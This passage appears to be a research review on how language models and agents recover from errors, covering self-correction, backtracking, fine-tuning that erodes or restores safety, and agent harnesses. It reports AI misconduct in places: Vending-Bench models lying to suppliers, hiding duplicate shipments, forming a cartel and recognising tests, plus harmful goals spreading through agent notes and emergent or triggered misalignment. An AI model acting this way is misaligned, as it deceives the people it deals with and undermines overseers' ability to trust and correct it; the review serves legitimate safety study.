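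If a model reaches the right answer after 80% of users' mistakes but only 28% of its own, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average across the 14 models was 64.5%. The models were often able to correct a mistake when it came from a user, but they used this ability much less on their own text.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In several popular collections of example answers, the typical answer contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. The typical answer contains 30 such words in one collection written by reasoning models and 170 in another. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrected mistakes reduced the blind spot by 76%.

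But the blind spot accounts for only a small part of the difficulty models have with real mistakes. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have been unable to solve the other problems. Mistakes can be inserted into problems that a model finds easy, while its own mistakes tend to occur in problems at the limit of its ability. High recovery rates from inserted mistakes are therefore weak evidence of how often a model will correct itself in ordinary use.

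Reasoning models have an advantage on some tasks. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares their accuracy with that of ordinary models on answers that contain at least one detected failure. On a set of competition maths problems, the reasoning models were right 40.8% of the time and the ordinary ones 17.8%. On a logic test that depends more on spotting patterns, the reasoning models did worse, with 11.1% right compared with 24.5% for the ordinary ones.

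#### A warning signal with nothing attached

A model's activations can contain information about a mistake without that information improving its answer. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether its reasoning would end in a wrong answer. The classifier's AUC on new problems was 0.95 for their best model and between 0.72 and 0.85 for the other four models tested this way. Yet the best model rated its confidence almost as high when it was wrong (4.55 out of 5) as when it was right (4.87).

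The classifier could have been detecting hard problems instead of mistakes. To check, the team had four models try the same problems several times and compared the right and wrong attempts at each problem. Wrong attempts got clearly higher error scores in three of the models, so problem difficulty can't fully explain the scores.

Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to fix the mistakes. Steering the model away from the "error" direction raised accuracy by four percentage points at most. Picking the attempt with the lowest error score never beat a majority vote and usually did worse. Asking the model to try again made it slightly less accurate overall, and even when the researchers asked only after answers they knew were wrong, accuracy rose by just one point. The experiments were small, with 200 problems or fewer, but in all of them detecting errors did little to help correct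 them.

Phan's team had more success with steering. They took the average difference in activations between runs that had silently corrected an inserted mistake and ordinary correct runs. Adding this direction made models better at finding errors, and subtracting it made them worse. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Yuan's result, because Yuan's direction marks reasoning that is going wrong, whereas Phan's comes from runs in which the model had already corrected a mistake. Finding an error is also easier than solving a problem the model has just got wrong.

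### Does "wait" mean that the model has found a mistake?

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me check" partway through their reasoning. These phrases sometimes mark the point where the model detects a mistake, but they can also be a habit learned from training examples.

Tsui added "Wait" after the inserted mistakes, which reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average without further training. But because Tsui supplied the word, the model didn't have to detect a mistake beforehand. The word seems to make the model check again, and it may then find the mistake.

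Adding "Wait" usually helps reasoning models less. When von Recum and colleagues added it after their changes to the models' reasoning, recovery on logic problems mostly rose by a few percentage points or less. After a wrong step it rose by less than one point, perhaps because these models already tend to stop and check. The largest gain, 20.5 points, came when they replaced an early step with the start of unrelated reasoning.

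The researchers also measured how often the models expressed doubt unprompted. Doubt rose sharply after most changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. It also rose slightly after a correct step written by another model. In one example, the model wrote "Wait", checked the step and confirmed that it was right. So doubt can be a response to unfamiliar text as well as to mistakes. When the researchers paraphrased the earlier working in a more confident style, the models expressed less doubt and made more errors, which suggests that these checks prevent some errors.

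The phrase can also appear without helping. Yang and colleagues read 30 answers in which their largest model had failed to recover from an irrelevant opening. In 29 of them, the model had stopped to reconsider at least once, but only to check details of the wrong problem.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of approach in over a million pieces of reasoning from three fairly small models. Only about 6% contained one, and those answers were usually less accurate than the others. This doesn't mean that changing approach did the harm, since a model is more likely to change course on a problem it is already struggling with. When the researchers prompted the models to reconsider, accuracy on competition maths rose by 8.41 points, with the benefit depending on how uncertain the model was at first.

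A better way to identify a real correction is to track the probability the model gives to the right answer as it writes. *Oops, Wait* (2026) uses this to sort uses of "wait" into those that come before a sudden jump in that probability, when the model is still looking for the answer, and those that come after it, when the model already has the answer and is checking it. A rise from 10% before "wait" to 80% a few sentences later would be good evidence of a correction, especially if removing the "wait" also removed the rise. If the probability was already 80% before "wait", the model had nothing to correct.

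Evaluations should also measure how often the phrase appears when nothing is wrong, because "wait" is uninformative if a model writes it in every answer, right or wrong. McKenzie's steered model made no restarts in thousands of undisturbed answers. Whether restarts succeed needs a separate measurement, because fine-tuning a related model made restarts more frequent but no more successful.

### Turning back from an unsafe answer

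Developers can also train a model to stop partway through an answer that it shouldn't give, using examples that begin with such an answer and then change to a refusal. Ordinary safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, according to *Backtracking for Safety* (2025). A model with only that training usually refuses at the start, but it has learned little about how to stop once it has begun to answer.

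*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) goes further and gives the model a way to discard what it has written. The developers add a reset token to the model's vocabulary. They first fine-tune the model on examples in which an unsafe beginning leads to this token and then to a safe answer. They then train it on pairs of answers to make it more likely to produce the better one. In use, the model can reset once per answer. The software removes everything before the reset, so the user receives only the new attempt. The discarded text remains available to the model, which may help it avoid the same problem.

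If a model has written 400 tokens and only the last 20 are unsafe, a full reset also throws away the 380 that were fine. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) proposes a more selective method, in which the model outputs the type of violation and then the number of tokens to go back. In this example, it would go back 20 tokens and continue from there. This keeps the acceptable text, but it requires the model to identify where the problem started as well as detect it.

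Either method also delays the answer. The software can't take back text the user has already read, so it has to hold some text until the model has had a chance to reset.

Unnecessary resets could easily outnumber necessary ones. Suppose one answer in 1,000 begins unsafely, and the model resets 90% of these but also 1% of harmless answers. In 1,000 answers, it will reset about 11 times, and about 10 of those resets will be unnecessary. An unnecessary reset wastes only a little of the user's time if the new answer is just as helpful, but the user loses a good answer if the model refuses instead. A fair test therefore has to include harmless requests and check the final answers instead of just counting resets.

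A reset also removes only the unsafe text and leaves whatever caused the model to write it. If the cause is in the prompt, it is still there on the next attempt. Llama-3.3-70B's restarts nearly always worked once the steering was off, but only about half worked while it continued. A model that resets after starting an unsafe answer may likewise have difficulty on its second attempt if the cause is still present.

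## What further training restores and what it erases

When a language model recovers within a single answer, its weights do not change. Fine-tuning is a deliberate disturbance that alters the weights, so it can permanently restore or erase a behaviour.

Developers usually train a language model first on a vast amount of text (pre-training) and then on a much smaller set of examples that teach it to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests (alignment training). Customers may then fine-tune it for a particular job. This fine-tuning often weakens the refusals, even if the new examples are harmless. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which ten examples were enough to compromise a model's safety.

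*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024; published in conference proceedings in 2025) proposes an explanation called elasticity. The paper claims that pre-trained models resist alignment training and that aligned models rebound towards their pre-training behaviour when trained further.

### The compression argument

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. If the model gives the next token a probability of *p*, encoding that token takes −log₂*p* bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. Training raises the probability the model gives to the training text, which is the same as reducing the bits needed to encode it.

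Ji and colleagues treat the pre-training data *D*₁, the alignment data *D*₂ and some new fine-tuning data *D*₃ as one pile of text that the model compresses together. The model's probabilities are then an average over the pile, in which each dataset counts in proportion to its size. They conclude that

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

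where *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ measure how well the model compresses the pre-training and alignment data, and Θ means "up to a constant factor". A little new data therefore changes the fit to the alignment data about *k* times as much as the fit to the pre-training data.

A simpler case shows where *k* comes from. Suppose 1,000 replies in the pre-training data comply with a request and 100 in the alignment data refuse it, so *k* is 10. A model that matches these frequencies refuses 100 times out of 1,100. Now suppose we add ten more replies that comply.

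| | Bits before | Bits after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding a refusal | 3.4594 | 3.4725 | +0.0131 |
| Encoding a reply that complies | 0.1375 | 0.1362 | −0.0013 |

The ten replies changed the fit to the alignment data ten times as much as the fit to the pre-training data. If the alignment data were a thousandth the size of the pre-training data, the ratio would be about 1,000.

The model in this example refuses only 9% of the time, which also exposes a problem with the argument. Real aligned models refuse most dangerous requests, since alignment training comes last and has far more influence than its share of the data suggests. The theorem assumes that the model trains on all the data together and that the probabilities in every dataset follow the same heavy-tailed distribution. The paper also defines its normalised rate as a constant minus the compression rate, so a higher value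 should mean better compression, but the text treats a higher value as worse. The theorem is a reasonable motivation for experiments, but it doesn't establish what happens when training stages follow one another.

### Resistance and rebound in experiments

To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on three datasets, saving three checkpoints from each run. They collected every checkpoint's answers to new prompts, then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers and later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although the gap ranged from almost nothing (0.1719 against 0.1721) to substantial (0.2268 against 0.3229). But the two directions use different texts. If earlier checkpoints write more predictable answers, almost any model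 would have a lower loss on them.

In their rebound experiments, Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models were trained to continue film reviews positively and then negatively, or to answer questions safely and then unsafely. Models trained on more examples of the desired behaviour started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The decline slowed after the initial drop.

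The film-review result also held when the team taught the negative style first and the positive style second, so rebound doesn't only lead back to bad behaviour. It also held for another training method, which teaches the model to prefer one answer over another.

Rebound was stronger in larger models. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones fell faster at first and then levelled off more. Rebound also grew stronger with more pre-training, as seen in checkpoints of the small model TinyLlama from 0.1 to 3 trillion tokens.

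A stronger pull towards pre-training is one possible reason. Larger models may also learn the new examples faster, or they may have the greater sensitivity to weight changes that Springer and colleagues found in overtrained models. A useful control would measure how quickly each model learns the negative behaviour without prior positive training.

### Is there really a spring?

Ji and colleagues compare the pre-training data to a stiff spring and the alignment data to a weak spring joined to it end to end. If the stiff spring is ten times as stiff as the weak one, stretching the pair by 11 cm stretches the stiff spring by 1 cm and the weak one by 10 cm.

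A stretched spring shortens as soon as we let go, but a fine-tuned model doesn't change until somebody trains it again. In the rebound experiments, the researchers trained the model back towards its earlier state. The spring analogy is therefore useful only if models move back further or faster than the new examples alone would move them.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, separate these effects mathematically. Each step of ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the training answer and lowers the probability of whatever the model currently tends to say. Huang and colleagues call the effect of the raising the driving force and the effect of the lowering the rebound force. For one-word answers, and in the simplest case, where training on one word doesn't spill over to similar words, the change in the share *S* of safe answers is proportional to

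$$S(1-S)\,\big[\underbrace{-S P_{+} + (1-S)P_{-}}_{\text{rebound}} + \text{drive}\,\big]$$

Here *P*₊ is the chance that two randomly chosen safe answers are identical, and *P*₋ is the same for unsafe answers. Suppose a model answers safely 90% of the time, always with the same refusal, and has ten equally common unsafe answers. The rebound is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If the model has ten equally common refusals instead, the rebound is only −0.08. Safety training that produces a narrow range of refusals should therefore be easier to undo.

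This rebound also differs from a spring's force because it acts only during training and, in this simple case, doesn't depend on the pre-trained model. If safe and unsafe answers are equally varied, it pushes the model towards answering safely half the time, whatever the model did originally. In the full theory, pre-training can still matter through how learning one answer affects others.

Huang and colleagues tested their predictions on models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. To test the effect of narrowness, they prepared four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single fixed refusal to answers in ten different styles. Models trained on the more varied sets reached higher safety scores. They also lost safety more slowly under later training than other models at the same level of safety.

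Safety also declined when the later training used Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers not specifically about safety. This comes closest to testing whether a model reverts without being pushed. But all the models had trained on Alpaca before their safety training, to learn to follow instructions, so training on it again pushes them towards an earlier state and isn't a neutral test.

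#### The same behaviour with different weights

Huang and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on safe answers, then on unsafe ones until its safety score returned to its starting value. Some effect of the safety training remained. The model's average log-probability per token on the safe answers was −1.376 before the safety training, −1.152 after 128 steps of it and the reversal, and −1.041 after 1,024 steps and the reversal. These figures correspond to typical token probabilities of about 25%, 32% and 35%.

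Some of the increase may come from the reversal itself, since the unsafe answers were responses to the same set of prompts. The stronger evidence is that when the researchers repeated the safety training, models that had received more of it before relearned faster, even though they started from the same score. Two models can behave alike but respond differently to the next disturbance, just as two homeostats can hold their magnets steady with different switch settings.

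### Safety in the first few words

Safety training could also be fragile because, as Xiangyu Qi and colleagues argued in 2024, it mostly shapes the first few tokens of an answer. Backtracking addresses the same weakness. Suppose an aligned model begins its replies to harmful requests with a refusal 99% of the time and with "Sure" the other 1%, and that it complies in 95% of the replies that begin with "Sure". Overall it complies about 1% of the time. If fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers makes the two openings equally likely, the model complies about 48% of the time, even though it continues from each opening just as it did before.

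Huang and colleagues' theory is compatible with this. The effect of changing a token's probability depends on how often the model reaches that point in the answer, and it always reaches the first token. Qi's account doesn't require any pull from the pre-training data, and it implies that a developer could make safety more durable by training the model to also refuse later in an answer. It doesn't explain the film review results as well, because those models rebounded without having any refusals to lose. Both explanations could be partly right.

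### Models made misaligned and brought back

Further training can also restore safe behaviour. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and at first it seemed very easy to reverse.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied the reversal in Qwen2.5-14B. They trained small add-on weights on risky financial advice, then on safe advice for the same questions, then on the risky advice again. They measured the share of misaligned answers to eight harmless questions, with 50 answers per question. This share spiked after training on the risky advice, and about 40 safe examples brought it down sharply. The model stayed aligned when training on the risky advice resumed, so the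 safe training appeared to have made it immune.

But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the risky advice could misalign the repaired model again. According to their abstract, the rapid realignment also largely disappeared, although they still describe realignment soon after the correction. The immunity, at least, seems to have come from the difference in length. They also failed to reproduce a sudden shift in the add-on weights that an earlier team had linked to the start of misalignment.

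Huang and colleagues also found that misalignment fell after only a few steps of training on benign answers. Their models later relearned the misaligned behaviour faster than they had first learned it.

The data used for repair affects what the training repairs. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares models that had learned to write insecure code and were then trained on either correct code or good health advice.

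The model trained on correct code was less likely to write insecure code than the one trained on health advice. Training on health advice mainly stopped the bad behaviour from spreading to other topics. In the terms used for the thermostat, training on correct code came closer to removing the fault, while training on health advice compensated for it.

#### What the standard tests miss

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for misalignment that survives the repair. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. After 10,000 examples, the rate of misaligned answers to the usual test questions was close to zero. The researchers then asked the same questions but told the model to format its answers as Python strings, which resembles the code training. The rate rose about tenfold, to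 0.41%, compared with 0% for a model never trained on insecure code.

This remainder is small, about four answers in 1,000, and came from only two of the eight questions. A test without the coding cue would still have missed most of it. The team found similar results when they used Alpaca for the repair and when they repeated the experiment on DeepSeek-V3.1.

### Knowledge that returns after unlearning

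Unlearning is training that tries to remove particular information from a model, such as private data. Huang and colleagues describe work by Hu and colleagues in which further training on a small amount of harmless, loosely related text brought back what a model had supposedly forgotten, because the unlearning had suppressed the answers without erasing what produced them.

Suppose a model states a fact in one wording 60% of the time and in another 30% of the time. Unlearning might cut these figures to 0.6% and 0.3%. The model now almost never states the fact, but the first wording is still twice as likely as the second. Huang and colleagues suggest that this remaining pattern may explain why later training on related text can raise both probabilities together. This explanation applies to information learned during fine-tuning and to unlearning methods that act on output probabilities, but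 not to methods that alter internal representations directly.

A model's failure to answer a question is therefore weak evidence that it has lost the information. A stricter test would be to retrain the model briefly on related text and then ask the question again.

### Making safe behaviour survive fine-tuning

Developers who suspect that some of their training data are bad can mix in plenty of good data to prevent the damage instead of repairing it later. Dubiński and colleagues found that this mostly hides the problem. After training on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers on the usual test, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt contained the coding cue. That is far more than the 0.41% that remained when the harmless conversation came after the insecure code, although the amounts of data differed.

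Another precaution, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour expected. If the instruction is to answer trivia questions wrongly, the model can learn to do so without becoming dishonest in general. The developer leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Dubiński and colleagues found that the instruction could become a trigger. When they restored the instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 22% of the time if it had been trained on another model's wrong answers, and about 12% if trained on its own.

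#### Leaving out the examples that change the model most

Bach and colleagues address the problem of harmless training data accidentally weakening safety. Their method uses each example's gradient, which measures how strongly the example would change the weights. The gradient is large when the model's own answer differs greatly from the training answer. In their datasets, this often happened when the training answer was one word and the aligned model would have written a paragraph.

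The method discards examples with an unusually high or low error from each batch of 32, which leaves about 22. It then calculates their gradients and trains on the six whose gradient sizes are closest to the median. It doesn't require a collection of safe examples.

The team fine-tuned three models on four tasks in a row: general instructions, school maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged across the four stages.

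| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Randomly chosen examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Penalty for changing the model's outputs | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Penalty for changing important weights | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Separate directions for each task's changes (O-LoRA) | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Examples with medium gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
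| Examples with the smallest gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

Choosing examples at random helped a little, but choosing them by gradient size helped much more. Choosing those with the smallest gradients preserved safety best but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points. Choosing those with medium gradients gave better task performance than ordinary fine-tuning on the two Qwen models and about the same on LLaMA.

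The advantage over O-LoRA is less certain. On LLaMA, the standard deviation was 17.3 points for medium gradients and 28.0 for O-LoRA, partly because safety varied between the four stages. The method also requires 51% more computation and doesn't fully preserve safety. Before any fine-tuning, only 2.1% of harmful requests succeeded on Qwen2.5-7B and 3.2% on LLaMA.

Bach and colleagues link their results to elasticity. Models that trained on the examples with the largest gradients ended up closer to the pre-trained model and further from the aligned one. Larger gradients would move a model further from its starting point in any case, so this doesn't show that models tend to return to their pre-trained state. But the choice of examples seems to matter more than the size of each step, because capping the gradients of all examples reduced successful attacks on Qwen2.5-7B only from 36.7% to 31.2%.

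The method protects the safeguards from accidental removal but not from deliberate removal, because anyone who can fine-tune the model without the filter can choose the examples the filter would have left out.

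## Recovery loops built around language-model agents

When a deployed language model fails partway through a long job, recovery depends on what it writes and on the ordinary software around it. An agent here is a language model working in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or sending an email. A program called a harness carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads before choosing again. The harness can also keep notes for the agent, run tests, restore old files and ask a person for help.

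Programs that recover from faults are much older than language models, and two ideas from that earlier work are useful here.

### A ring that recovers from any state

Dijkstra (1974), in *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control*, asked whether a group of machines could recover from a bad overall state when each machine exchanges information only with its neighbours. He called a system self-stabilising if it always reaches a legitimate state after a finite number of moves, whatever state it starts in and whichever machine moves next. He also required every possible move from a legitimate state to lead to another legitimate state.

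Suppose three machines in a ring share a printer, and a state is legitimate when exactly one of them has permission to print. Each machine stores a number from 0 to 2. Machine 0 has permission when its number equals machine 2's, and it passes permission on by adding 1 to its number (going from 2 back to 0). Machine 1 or 2 has permission when its number differs from the previous machine's, and it passes permission on by copying the previous machine's number.

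| Numbers in machines 0, 1 and 2 | Machines with permission | Machine that moves next |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 0 | 0, 1 and 2 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

A fault has given all three machines permission at the start. After two moves only one machine has it, and permission then passes around the ring indefinitely.

Permission can't disappear, because if machines 1 and 2 both lack it, all three machines hold the same number and machine 0 has it. Extra permissions can't last. Machines 1 and 2 hold at most two of the three possible numbers and can only copy, so machine 0 eventually reaches a number that neither of them holds. It then can't move until that number has passed through machine 1 to machine 2, and by then all three hold the same number. The same argument works for a larger ring, provided there are at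 least as many possible numbers as machines.

No machine in the ring checks whether the whole ring is in a legitimate state, and none diagnoses the fault. The designer doesn't need a list of possible faults either. *Dijkstra's stabilizing token ring algorithm* (2015) explains that this approach assumes a fault can corrupt the state in any way.

The guarantee covers the stored numbers but not the rules. When the numbers are 1, 1, 2, only machine 2 can move, so the ring stops if that machine breaks down. The guarantee also doesn't cover harm done before the system returns to a legitimate state. Three machines printing at once might only waste some paper, but an agent in a bad state could send emails that nobody can recall.

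### Monitor, analyse, plan, execute

In 2003 Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess of IBM described a loop that would let large computer systems manage themselves. Its four stages share a store of knowledge about the system. Suppose a web server that usually responds in 0.2 seconds starts taking three. The monitoring stage records the delay, and the analysis stage finds that the server's memory has been filling up since the last update. The planning stage produces a plan to send visitors to a spare server and reinstall the previous version, and the execution stage carries it out. Monitoring then shows whether the response time has recovered.

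In traditional self-managing software, engineers write most of the rules for analysis and planning in advance. In an agent, the language model often does the analysis and planning itself, so it can deal with faults that nobody listed, but it may also be diagnosing its own mistakes.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, describe the agent's loop in the language of cybernetics:

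$$c_{t+1} = f(c_t, a_t, o_t)$$

Here *c* is the context (all the text the model currently has to work from), *a* is the model's action and *o* is the result. The context is the state of the system, the model is the regulator, and the result is the feedback. Unlike a thermostat, whose wiring forces the heater to respond to the temperature, a model doesn't have to respond to a line of text. It may continue with its original plan even when the context shows that a test failed. Wang and colleagues call this feedback blindness.

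### One failed command

Suppose an agent has to copy 500 customer records into a new database, and its copying command stops after 120.

Most commands return an exit code, which is 0 for success and some other number for failure, so the harness can detect a failure by reading this code. Wang and colleagues recommend that the harness block the next command after a failure until the model has written a diagnosis. This doesn't guarantee a good diagnosis, but it makes the failure harder to ignore.

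The agent should start its diagnosis with read-only commands. It counts the records in the new database, finds 120, and sees from the error message that the connection timed out.

Retrying a failed action makes sense if the cause is temporary. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of timing out, three attempts will all time out only 0.8% of the time. But if the action failed because a password expired, every retry with that password will fail too.

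A retry can also make things worse. If the command starts again from the first record, the database will contain 120 duplicates. Engineers call an action idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a price to $3 is idempotent, but raising it by $1 isn't.

The agent in this example can avoid duplicates by rolling back if the harness saved a copy of the database before the command ran. The agent restores that copy and tries again.

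If the agent's notes still list 120 records as finished after the database is restored, the agent may resume at record 121 and leave out the first 120. Restoring the entire context would fix the notes, but it would also remove any trace of the failure, and the agent might repeat the mistake. It would be better to restore the database, correct the notes and keep a short account of what went wrong.

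If several attempts fail, the harness should stop and refer the problem to a person, along with the error message and a list of what the agent has tried. The number of attempts is a compromise, because if the harness refers every timeout, the person will soon approve requests without reading them.

### Where the loop breaks

A command that copies records into a database might return 0, the exit code for success, after silently skipping every name with an accent. The harness would detect no failure, so it would not retry the command or roll it back. Counting the records and comparing a sample with the originals would catch more errors than checking the exit code. Late detection makes recovery harder, since any work that relied on the incomplete database may need redoing.

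Some actions cannot be undone. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harness label each command as read-only, recoverable or destructive. Read-only commands run freely, recoverable ones require a certain level of confidence from the model, and destructive ones require much higher confidence and a person's approval. This rule is sensible, but it depends on the labels. An email or a payment can be just as hard to undo as a destructive command, even if it deletes no files. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* recounts a simulation in which GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before receiving an order specification, then learned that the supplier had gone out of business.

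Restarting an agent doesn't always clear a fault, because the harness may load the same bad notes into the new session. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested how far a harmful goal could spread this way. They prompted an agent to have a harmful goal in a session where it couldn't act on it. A fresh agent without the goal then worked on an unrelated task with access to the first agent's saved notes.

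Across 11 models and 20 scenarios, the later agent picked up the goal from the notes and acted on it in 58% of runs when the prompt had stated the goal explicitly, sometimes with a hint that the agent should carry it into later sessions. The rate was 18% when the prompt described only what the agent valued. These figures measure how well notes can transmit a bad goal and don't show how often ordinary agents develop one.

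The goals could persist through 100 sessions of unrelated work. In one comparison, having a language model check the notes cut the rate from 71% to 34%. Removing the memory tool cut it to 11% rather than zero because agents wrote to ordinary files instead.

In Dijkstra's ring, the machines soon overwrite a wrong number by copying their neighbours, but an agent may have no process that overwrites a bad note. The harness could at least record which session wrote each note, so that an operator could remove all the notes from a session that went wrong.

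### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Developers often use a second language model to check an agent's work. Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake in 10% of tasks. A checker that catches 80% of these mistakes leaves undetected mistakes in 2% of all tasks. But if the checker is a similar model and misses 80% of the mistakes because it is prone to the same errors, they remain in 8% of tasks. Counting database records may be a better check, since it doesn't rely on either model.

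In *Gubernaut*, Sharma (2026) raises a related objection to using one language model to guard another, and proposes a controller made of ordinary code instead. Gubernaut deals with an agent's tone under hostility, not with task errors, but it applies homeostasis to a language model quite literally.

A small language model rates each incoming message for intensity *I*, from 0 to 1, and for valence *v*, from −1 (hostile) to +1 (friendly). The controller uses these ratings to update a number called arousal, *A*:

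$$P = I \times \max(0, -v), \qquad A \leftarrow A + gP - d$$

The constants *g* and *d* set how fast arousal rises and falls, and the controller keeps *A* within fixed limits. Sharma hasn't published the constants, so this example assumes *g* = 0.4 and *d* = 0.1. A message with intensity 0.9 and valence −0.8 raises arousal by about 0.19, and four such messages raise it from 0 to 0.75. A friendly apology has a *P* of 0, so three apologies then lower arousal to 0.45. While arousal is high, the controller sends the main model an instruction to respond to the evidence and not the hostility, and, where the model allows it, makes its word choice less random.

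An early version had no valence rating, so the controller treated an emotionally intense apology as another attack, and arousal rose when it should have fallen. After Sharma fixed this, the main model still replied defensively because it had no information that the conflict was over. He added a message with that information, but it sometimes appeared during an attack, so he restricted it to turns when the input was friendly or neutral.

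Sharma, who developed Gubernaut, also ran the tests. He used four models both to write replies and to judge them, which gives 16 combinations. The replies were significantly calmer with the controller in 13 of these. On a five-point scale, the improvement was between 1.12 and 1.80 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but at most 0.18 for GPT-5.5, whose replies were already calm without the controller.

The tests didn't include a model with a fixed instruction to stay calm, so they can't establish that the feedback loop is necessary. Sharma points to arousal rising during an attack and falling afterwards, but the code computes arousal, so this mainly confirms that the code works as written.

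He hasn't tested the controller adversarially either. It reads only numbers, so an attacker can't slip written instructions into it. But the model that produces two of those numbers reads the messages, and it could rate a hostile message as friendly if the tone is warm.

Gubernaut is closer to a thermostat than to Ashby's homeostat. It responds to a disturbance by choosing from a fixed set of instructions, and its constants stay the same even if those instructions don't work.

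### A simulated year in business

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests how well agents cope with a long series of disturbances. A model receives $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, trying to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Deliveries arrive late, suppliers cheat or close down, and customers demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. A run ends early if the model fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

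In the original Vending-Bench, from early 2025, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs found that every model had some runs in which it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or went off on a tangent. Models rarely recovered from those tangents. The breakdowns didn't coincide with the context filling up, so that probably didn't cause them.

Scores on the newer version have risen quickly. The table combines the November 2026 results in 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) with figures from Andon Labs' leaderboard and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Futurism is the source for Gemini 3 Pro.

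| Model | Average balance after a year, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Just under $5,500 |

Andon Labs reports averages from five or six runs per model, so small differences mean little. The margin on Opus 5's score, for example, is $2,094 either way.

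Andon Labs reports that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse, which is an improvement on 2025. But the best models also find good prices, so the final balance reflects both bargaining and recovery. A more direct test of recovery would close the same supplier on the same day in half the runs, then measure how long each model took to restock and how much profit it lost.

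The balance is the benchmark's only measure of success, so dishonesty also doesn't count as an error to correct. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes, so one dishonest decision could shape what it did for the rest of the year.

According to 新智元, which relays Andon Labs' account, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test, recalled details from the benchmark's paper, and treated supplier closures and customer complaints as likely traps. It placed only small orders and paid about 40% more for the same goods, though Andon Labs attributes only part of its low score to caution. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and its sister model suspected they were being tested more often than other recent Claude models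 did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model may well respond differently to a supplier's bankruptcy if it thinks it was staged.

Results outside simulations are fewer and much less impressive. In 2025 a version of Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It lost money and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has AIs start real businesses, including one selling funeral programmes that made two sales and lost $503. New businesses often lose money, so we can't infer much about recovery from these results, but a simulated profit isn't strong evidence that an agent can handle real suppliers and customers.

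### Goal drift

An agent can recover from every error and still end up doing the wrong job because of goal drift, a gradual shift in what it is working towards. Wang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that loses track of the original specification over hundreds of edits, each aimed at passing the next test.

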